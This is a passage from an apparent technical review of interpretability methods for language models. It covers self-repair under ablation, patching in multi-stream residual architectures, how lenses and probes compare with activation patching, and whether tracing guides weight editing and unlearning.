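If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Experiments across several model families found that self-repair is incomplete on average and varies greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a helpful head improves the prediction. Possibly 30% of the repair comes from the normalisation just before the output, because removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, and dividing by a smaller length amplifies everything that remains.

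### Backup or constant opposition?

"Repair" suggests that some components become active only after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many were already working against the removed signal. Four models judged statements as true or false, and one or two neurons in each model carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons gradually, with λ = 1 for its normal value, 0 for a neutral midpoint and −1 for its value on the opposite statement. They then measured the contribution E of 81 small units further on, such as single neurons. In 68 of them, it changed approximately along a straight line:

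$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

γ was negative in 52 of the 68 units, so these units counteract the signal in ordinary runs and counteract it less as it weakens. This can look like repair even though nothing has switched on. The line also predicted contributions at intermediate values of λ that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. However, they tested only one task at one token position, and chose units whose weights relate to words for truth and falsity.

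In the formula, setting the signal to neutral changes λ by 1, while noising with the opposite statement changes it by 2. Apparent repair should therefore be twice as large in studies that use this kind of noising, even if the model responds in exactly the same way.

Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The strength of this correction depends on the previous layer's output, so weakening that output should weaken the correction. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern, so these corrections can't explain every case of self-repair.

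Both processes may occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from the context. The response of backup components grew, while the effect of heads that suppress copying fell almost to zero.

Comparing noising with denoising can help distinguish constant opposition from a backup that takes over. Constant opposition would weaken a component's effect in both directions, whereas a backup would mainly weaken the effect of noising. Name Mover Head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small looks more like the second case, because its effect is much larger under denoising than under noising when the corrupted prompts use unrelated names. However, replacing all the names changes much else in the run. Heads labelled as backups also behave differently from each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the Name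 Movers raises the noising effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 but hardly changes the effects of three other backup heads.

### What self-repair does to a noising map

Self-repair makes important components look unimportant on a noising map. The effect is strongest when the experimenter corrupts a single head, because later components at that position still receive the rest of the clean stream and can use it to compensate.

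Noising a residual cell removes that help because it replaces the whole stream at one position. Any compensation has to use information from other positions. For example, after a patch at the final token, later attention layers can read the clean source again and restore what the patch removed.

An experimenter can check whether the model normally relies on a cell that looks dark on a noising map by corrupting that cell together with other positions that might hold the same information. Holding later components at their clean-run outputs, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads, shows how much of the remaining performance depends on those components responding to the corruption.

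### Models with several residual streams

In some recent models, a token position has several residual streams in parallel. An architecture called hyper-connections keeps n streams as the rows of a matrix X. Each attention or MLP part F updates them as follows:

$$X \leftarrow H_{\text{res}}X + H_{\text{post}}^\top F(H_{\text{pre}}X)$$

The weights in H_pre combine the streams into one input, H_post distributes the output among them, and H_res mixes the existing streams. A cell is now specified by layer, position and stream, so with four streams a full sweep takes four times as many runs. Patching the source embedding now guarantees a recovery of 1 only if all four streams are patched, because any unpatched stream still holds the corrupted word.

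In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this kind with 781 million parameters, 36 layers and four streams. They patched one stream at one layer at a time between prompts that differed in a single word. The model passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 prompts, too few for a right-or-wrong metric, so they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far patching moved the predicted distribution over all tokens. Streams 0 and 2 had larger effects than streams 1 and 3. Most effects were small or faded with depth, but stream 2 remained influential well into the middle layers.

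Next, they set two streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and calculated how much of the damage this undid:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{KL_{\text{one restored}}}{KL_{\text{both removed}}}$$

They kept the mixing weights at their normal values throughout, so the test doesn't capture changes in how the model routes information between streams. The table shows averages over all layers.

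| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, because restoring either one undoes most of the damage. Streams 1 and 3 have similar representations by a standard measure, but they aren't interchangeable, since restoring stream 3 helps about 16 percentage points more than restoring stream 1. The researchers found no pair in which both streams were necessary and neither helped enough without the other.

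The percentages are weaker evidence for redundancy than they appear. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two streams each add the same amount to the correct answer's logit, using different information. Removing both causes twice the change of removing one, and so four times the divergence. Restoring one then recovers 1 − 1/4, or 75%, of the divergence, even though neither stream holds a copy of the other's information. This calculation is only approximate because setting streams to zero is a large change, but most of the values in the table are fairly close to 75%.

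The model had also trained on only about 3.2 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a four-stream model with 284 billion parameters, trained on over 32 trillion. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a typical attention or MLP sublayer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses about two streams. Streams 0 and 1 supply most of the input in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 supply most of it in the second half. A patch to one stream could therefore have little effect at first and matter many layers later, when the model starts to read from that stream.

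Mixing between the streams happens mainly in the first half of the layers. When Zhao and colleagues turned it off in layers 22 to 42, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1.9%, compared with 41% for layers 0 to 21. So in the later layers, a patched vector stays mostly in its own stream until an attention or MLP part reads it.

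## Do decoding and weight editing agree with the map?

Patching measures what the rest of the model does with a vector. Decoding shows what an observer can learn from the vector, and weight editing shows where a permanent change to the model alters its answers. Decoding and weight editing often point to different layers than the patching map does. Most of these disagreements cast doubt on conclusions people draw from the map rather than on the map itself.

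### What a decoder measures

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as which country a city is in, from the vector in one cell. A lens instead turns the vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix U to a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{logit lens}(l,i) = U\,\text{norm}\big(h(l,i)\big)$$

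The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first multiplies the vector by a matrix J_l, which estimates how a small change at layer l alters the top of the model, averaged over many texts:

$$\text{J-lens}(l,i) = U\,\text{norm}\big(J_l\,h(l,i)\big)$$

Probes and lenses don't account for the other positions in the prompt or for what later layers do with the vector being decoded. Information can therefore be easy to decode from a cell even when patching that cell has no effect. The information may be the same in both prompts, later tokens may already have read it, another position may hold a usable copy, or the model may not use it for this task.

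In the opposite case, patching a cell changes the output, but a decoder can't tell the two runs apart from that cell's vector. The vector must differ between the runs, so some function of it can distinguish them, and this particular decoder failed to do so. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that is present from information that a linear probe can extract. In one case it describes, a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

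The model can also serve as the decoder. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, describe Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a different prompt designed to reveal its content. For example, they copy the vector for "Spain" into a placeholder in a prompt about a country's largest city and check whether the model produces "Madrid". Patchscopes beat probes in early layers on seven of eight tasks, while probes did better in some later layers on four tasks. The scoring favored Patchscopes, because an answer counted if it appeared for any choice of receiving layer. Success also doesn't show that the vector contained "Madrid", since the layers after the patch could have retrieved it from "Spain".

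*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* applied Patchscopes to multi-token names along its minimal paths. Patchscopes recovered the full name at any point on only 12.9% of Llama's paths and 9.1% of Qwen's, even though every layer on those paths was necessary for the answer.

### Reading and patching the same grid

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer that decodes and patches the same layer-by-token grid. In one example, using the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B-it, the prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with Russia. Replacing the Russia cell with the corresponding cell from a matching prompt about Japan changes the answer from Moscow to Tokyo up to layer 21, but has no effect from layer 22 onward.

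A harder prompt requires two facts: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Zahedi and colleagues copied cells from the same question about Oakland, whose answer is Sacramento. They also tried a smaller edit that swaps only the state. If d_o and d_n are the J-lens directions for the old and new words, the swap is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d_o)\,d_o + s\,|h\cdot d_o|\,d_n$$

It removes the old word's component and adds s = 4 times as much of the new word's. The first two rows of the table are for the Dallas prompt, and the third covers 40 pairs of US cities.

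| Measurement | City token | Final token |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens ranks "Texas" in its top five | From layer 6 | From layer 23 |
| Copying the whole cell changes the answer | Up to layer 24 | From layer 25 |
| Swapping the state gives the new state's capital | 92% at layer 21 | At most 8% |

Before the handoff, decoding helps identify which part of the Dallas cell matters, while copying the cell shows only that it matters. Swapping the state works about as often as copying the whole cell, but swapping the city's name works in only 65% of pairs. The model therefore seems to rely on the state it has already computed at the city token.

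Decoding and patching disagree after the handoff. "Texas" becomes the J-lens's top word at the city token only at layer 28, several layers after copying that cell has stopped affecting the answer. The layer with the clearest reading is therefore not the one where the cell matters most.

From layer 25 onward, copying the final token's whole cell changes the answer, and "Texas" is the J-lens's top word there. But swapping the state at this token almost never produces the new capital, and on the Dallas prompt it makes the model answer "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city token rather than at the final token.

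The failed swap is weaker evidence than the successful one, because the J-lens direction may not be the one that later layers use at the final token. In a separate test, pushing the final token towards a chosen answer along the logit lens direction worked for at least 90% of prompts from layers 6 to 8 onwards, whereas the J-lens direction reached that level only at layers 22 to 30. For the same word, the two directions are nearly perpendicular at layer 8, with an average cosine of 0.06. The patching result at the final token holds either way, but we can't safely assume that the cell matters because of the word that a lens finds in it.

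The choice of lens also changes when information seems to appear. On the 25 US prompts the model answers correctly, the J-lens ranks the state in its top five at the city token from a median of layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22. The logit lens shows which word the model would output at that position, and the state's name does not usually follow "Dallas". With the logit lens alone, the state would seem to appear just before the handoff.

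Even the order in which words become readable can mislead about how a model reaches its answer. On similar questions about cities around the world, swapping the country at the city token gives the new country's capital in 98% of pairs, which suggests that the model uses the country to find the capital. The capital nevertheless appears at the final token no later than the country in 77% of cases, which on its own would look like a memorised shortcut from city to capital.

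### An effect that the lens misses

The same study includes clear cases of cells that matter but are not decodable. Zahedi and colleagues used prompts with five worked examples and tried to change the model's answer by editing the last word of the question, such as the country whose capital the model has to name.

| Task | Copying the whole cell | Swapping along the J-lens direction |
|---|---|---|
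| Country to capital | 99% | 73% |
| Product to company | 95% | 45% |
| Word to antonym | 80% | 0% |
| English to French | 88% | 1% |

For antonyms and translations, the copied cell carries the new word into the model's computation, but the J-lens ranks that word only about 200th at the word's own position at layer 4. For countries, the J-lens ranks the country first or second at its own position from layer 1.

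Words with more dictionary senses tend to rank worse, with a correlation of 0.45 for antonyms and 0.71 for translations. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that this happens because J_l averages over many contexts, which preserves what a word does consistently. A word such as "flat", with 24 senses, does different things in different contexts. The J-lens first ranks "comfortable" in its top five at layer 23, after the handoff, so a map of J-lens readings would be blank at this word at every layer where the model uses it. These results cover one model and single-token words, but they show that a blank reading is poor evidence against a bright cell.

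Zahedi and colleagues also decoded answers without patching. They asked 400 questions with an instruction to reason step by step and kept the 258 that the model answered correctly. For 89% to 92% of the questions about a single fact, a lens ranked the final answer first somewhere in the prompt, before the reasoning began. The figure was 39% to 43% for questions that combine two facts and 5% to 7% for ordering puzzles. As the paper acknowledges, these readings don't show that the model uses the early answer. One could test that by patching the cells that contain the early answer and checking whether the reasoning and the final answer change.

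### Editing only what a probe reads

A whole-cell patch replaces everything in a vector, while a probe usually concerns one property. To compare them more directly, researchers edit only the part of the vector that the probe relies on. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they can delete that part or replace it with its clean value:

$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - (w\cdot h)\,w$$

$$h_{\text{replaced}} = h_{\text{corrupted}} + \big[w\cdot(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})\big]\,w$$

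Deleting the information, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls amnesic probing, tests whether the model needs it. Replacing the information tests whether it is sufficient to change the behaviour.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) compares patching with decoding in models that predict closing brackets. The researchers made the patching map by replacing an opening bracket with one of another type. After layer 1, nearly all the recovery was at the position where the model predicts the matching closing bracket. A probe could also decode distances in the bracket structure, but deleting the 2, 4 or 8 dimensions it used had no effect on behaviour, while deleting the same number of random dimensions substantially reduced accuracy. This is consistent with the map, which traces bracket type rather than distance because its prompts differ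 in type. High recovery and an accurate probe at the same location may therefore concern different information.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found two kinds of information in the same cells by patching the line breaks after the options in multiple-choice questions. A single probe direction that marks the correct option transferred best when the researchers matched options by letter. When they rearranged the text of the options, whole-cell patches worked much better if they matched options by content. The whole cell evidently holds detailed information about the option's text that the probe direction leaves out.

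A probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned features. Removing features that affect both the probe and the model's output flipped the output much more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing features that affect only the probe changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behaviour.

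### Frame order in video models

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* compares probes with residual patches in models that answer questions about videos. Qwen3-VL-4B answers 70.3% of the questions correctly when the frames are in order and 56.8% when they are shuffled. Restoring the clean vectors at all the image positions in the first three layers brings accuracy back to 70.6%.

The study also trained a linear probe to identify which frame occupies each place in the video. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, and the probe reaches 27% at the input of layer 3 and 84% at the input of layer 20. So the patches work in layers where the probe can barely decode the order of the frames.

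This is weak evidence of a hidden code for frame order in the early layers. The architecture guarantees recovery from a patch this large if the patch also covers the layers where Qwen3-VL adds image features again. In the early layers, frame order lies mostly in how the frames are arranged across positions. The probe takes the average vector of one frame at a time, and that vector may not contain the frame's place in the sequence. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* has a similar problem with vision transformers, because its probes had to predict the total number of objects from one randomly chosen token.

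In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers kept the frames in order but reversed the position numbers that the model's attention layers use. They then restored the exact clean vectors at the input of layer 3 but left the position numbers reversed in all later layers. The table shows the probe's accuracy.

| Layer input | Normal run | Reversed positions | Reversed positions, clean vectors restored at layer 3 |
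|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| 8 | 47% | 15% | 16% |
| 20 | 84% | 18% | 18% |

The patch did not improve the model's answers either. With reversed positions, accuracy was 65.5% both with and without the clean vectors. Full recovery isn't guaranteed, because the later layers use different position numbers in the two runs. Both methods therefore indicate that the decodable order and the damage from reversing the positions arise after layer 3.

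Shuffling the frames lowers the model's accuracy by 13.5 points, while reversing the positions lowers it by only 4.8, even though the probe's accuracy falls almost to chance. These results do not show that the model's answers depend on the code that the probe decodes. The model must still be getting much of the frame order in some other way, or in a form that a probe trained on normal runs can't detect.

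The study also includes a case where a probe decodes well but patching has little effect. In Molmo2-O-7B, a probe identifies the frame with 68% accuracy at layer 20. But restoring the clean image vectors in layers 18 to 35 raises the model's accuracy only from 54.7% to 57.0%, compared with 71.8% for unshuffled videos. A handoff would produce this result if the text tokens had taken in the shuffled frames before layer 18.

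### Does tracing show where to edit a fact?

Weight editing seems to be a more practical test. If a method finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues used this reasoning to develop ROME, which makes a small change to the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the reasoning fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a false one, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They edited layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and eight other layers from 1 to 28. The rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

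$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

They located each fact with the noise-based tracing of Meng and colleagues, using windows of five MLP layers. They measured the tracing effect as the recovery in the right answer's probability and, for each layer, took the highest value over all tokens.

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing identified the best layer to edit, facts with a strong effect at layer 6 should have been easier to change there. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains across all layers.

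| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The 94.7% figure needs careful interpretation. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so much of the difference between layers probably comes from failures at the last one. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to predict.

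This ceiling can't explain the whole result. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing goals: restoring the model's answer under noise, erasing the fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject. They tested each goal with four editing methods, two of which used ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to overcome the same kind of noise used in the tracing experiment. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with other window sizes.

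These experiments are only indirect evidence about residual maps, because they restored windows of five MLP outputs rather than single residual cells. A residual map would probably be no better as a guide to editing, since it doesn't show which MLP retrieves the fact. It can suggest the layer at which patching the subject stops affecting the answer, but a weight edit may still work after that layer. ROME still worked at layer 25 of 28, by which point later tokens probably already contain most of the subject information used for the answer. ROME calculates a change that will force the new answer, whereas a patch inserts a vector that the model produced for another prompt.

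Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where the model's activations carry factual information, but they treat where a change to the weights works best as a separate question. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Their result counts against choosing an edit layer from a tracing map, and against treating a successful edit as proof that the map shows where the fact is stored.

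The minimal-path study offers a related explanation. A name must pass through several steps, so an edit can succeed by changing one of them even if the edited layer doesn't store the fact. This fits edits in early layers better than late ones, because the necessary steps at the name usually end well before the middle of the model and wouldn't explain a successful edit near the top. GPT-J may differ, and the study did not edit any weights. One test would be whether edits work better at layers on a fact's own path than at layers the path skips.

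### Edits at random locations

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a stronger reason not to use editing to confirm a location. They studied Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they used probes to choose the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguish truthful from untruthful answers.

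They first added a fixed vector to each head's output, based on the average difference between truthful and untruthful answers. This worked far better at the chosen heads than at random ones, which looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads control truthfulness. Then they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. This edit worked about as well at the chosen heads as fine-tuning across the whole model, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and five of these edits were as effective, though none of the five heads had high probing accuracy.

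The first comparison was misleading because the fixed vectors came from the same activations that the probes had used to choose the heads. Heads with low probing accuracy probably received poor edits, which made their locations look unimportant.

Wang and Veitch's result weakens a common way of supporting a patching map, in which researchers find a bright region, train an edit there and treat success as confirmation. Without equally well-trained edits elsewhere, success shows only that the location can influence the behaviour. The result isn't a test of patching maps, because Wang and Veitch chose their locations with probes. It also doesn't carry over directly to copying a cell, which involves no search for a vector that works.

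### Does unlearning need the right weights?

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a model while preserving the rest. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether it helps to change only the weights that store that knowledge. They worked with value vectors, the vectors whose weighted sum is an MLP's output. Their models had learned 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors and had to forget 10% of them.

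First, they compared a random 10% of value vectors with the 10% that three existing methods chose as most relevant to that knowledge. A higher score means a better balance between forgetting and retaining.

| How they chose the value vectors | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

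Choosing vectors at random worked better in both models, though only slightly in Llama. The methods might have chosen the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues created a case in which they knew the right ones. They trained a model on the facts to be retained, then taught it the other facts while updating only a random 10% of its value vectors. They then tried to remove those other facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

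Knowing the right location gave no clear advantage. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, no difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). With only five random seeds per comparison, a small advantage could have gone undetected, but a large one would probably have shown up. Even a perfect map of stored knowledge might therefore not improve this kind of unlearning.

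In a newer study, *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found that location does matter for the stricter goal of erasing knowledge rather than suppressing it. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. They confined each group's details to a separate, randomly chosen 5% of the weights used for storage. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the details in the models' answers but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method given the true locations erased the details more thoroughly and resisted those attacks.

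Lee and colleagues judged success by the balance between forgetting and retaining in the model's outputs, while Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge could return. Many changes may stop a model from giving an answer, but fewer may remove the stored information that leads to it. *LACUNA*'s design also favours precise edits because the details to be kept are in different weights from those to be forgotten, whereas in Lee and colleagues' models, training on the retained facts had updated all the weights.

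*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares intervening on the components that causal tracing ranks highest with intervening on MLP layers that manual analysis had linked to looking up facts. The reasoning is that changing only the components that extract a fact leaves it in the residual stream, where a different prompt might still reach it. A workshop version, *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, reports that unlearning held up better across question formats and against retraining when changes targeted components by their role in factual recall than when changes were unrestricted. Choosing such targets requires knowing which layers look up the fact, which a residual map can't show.
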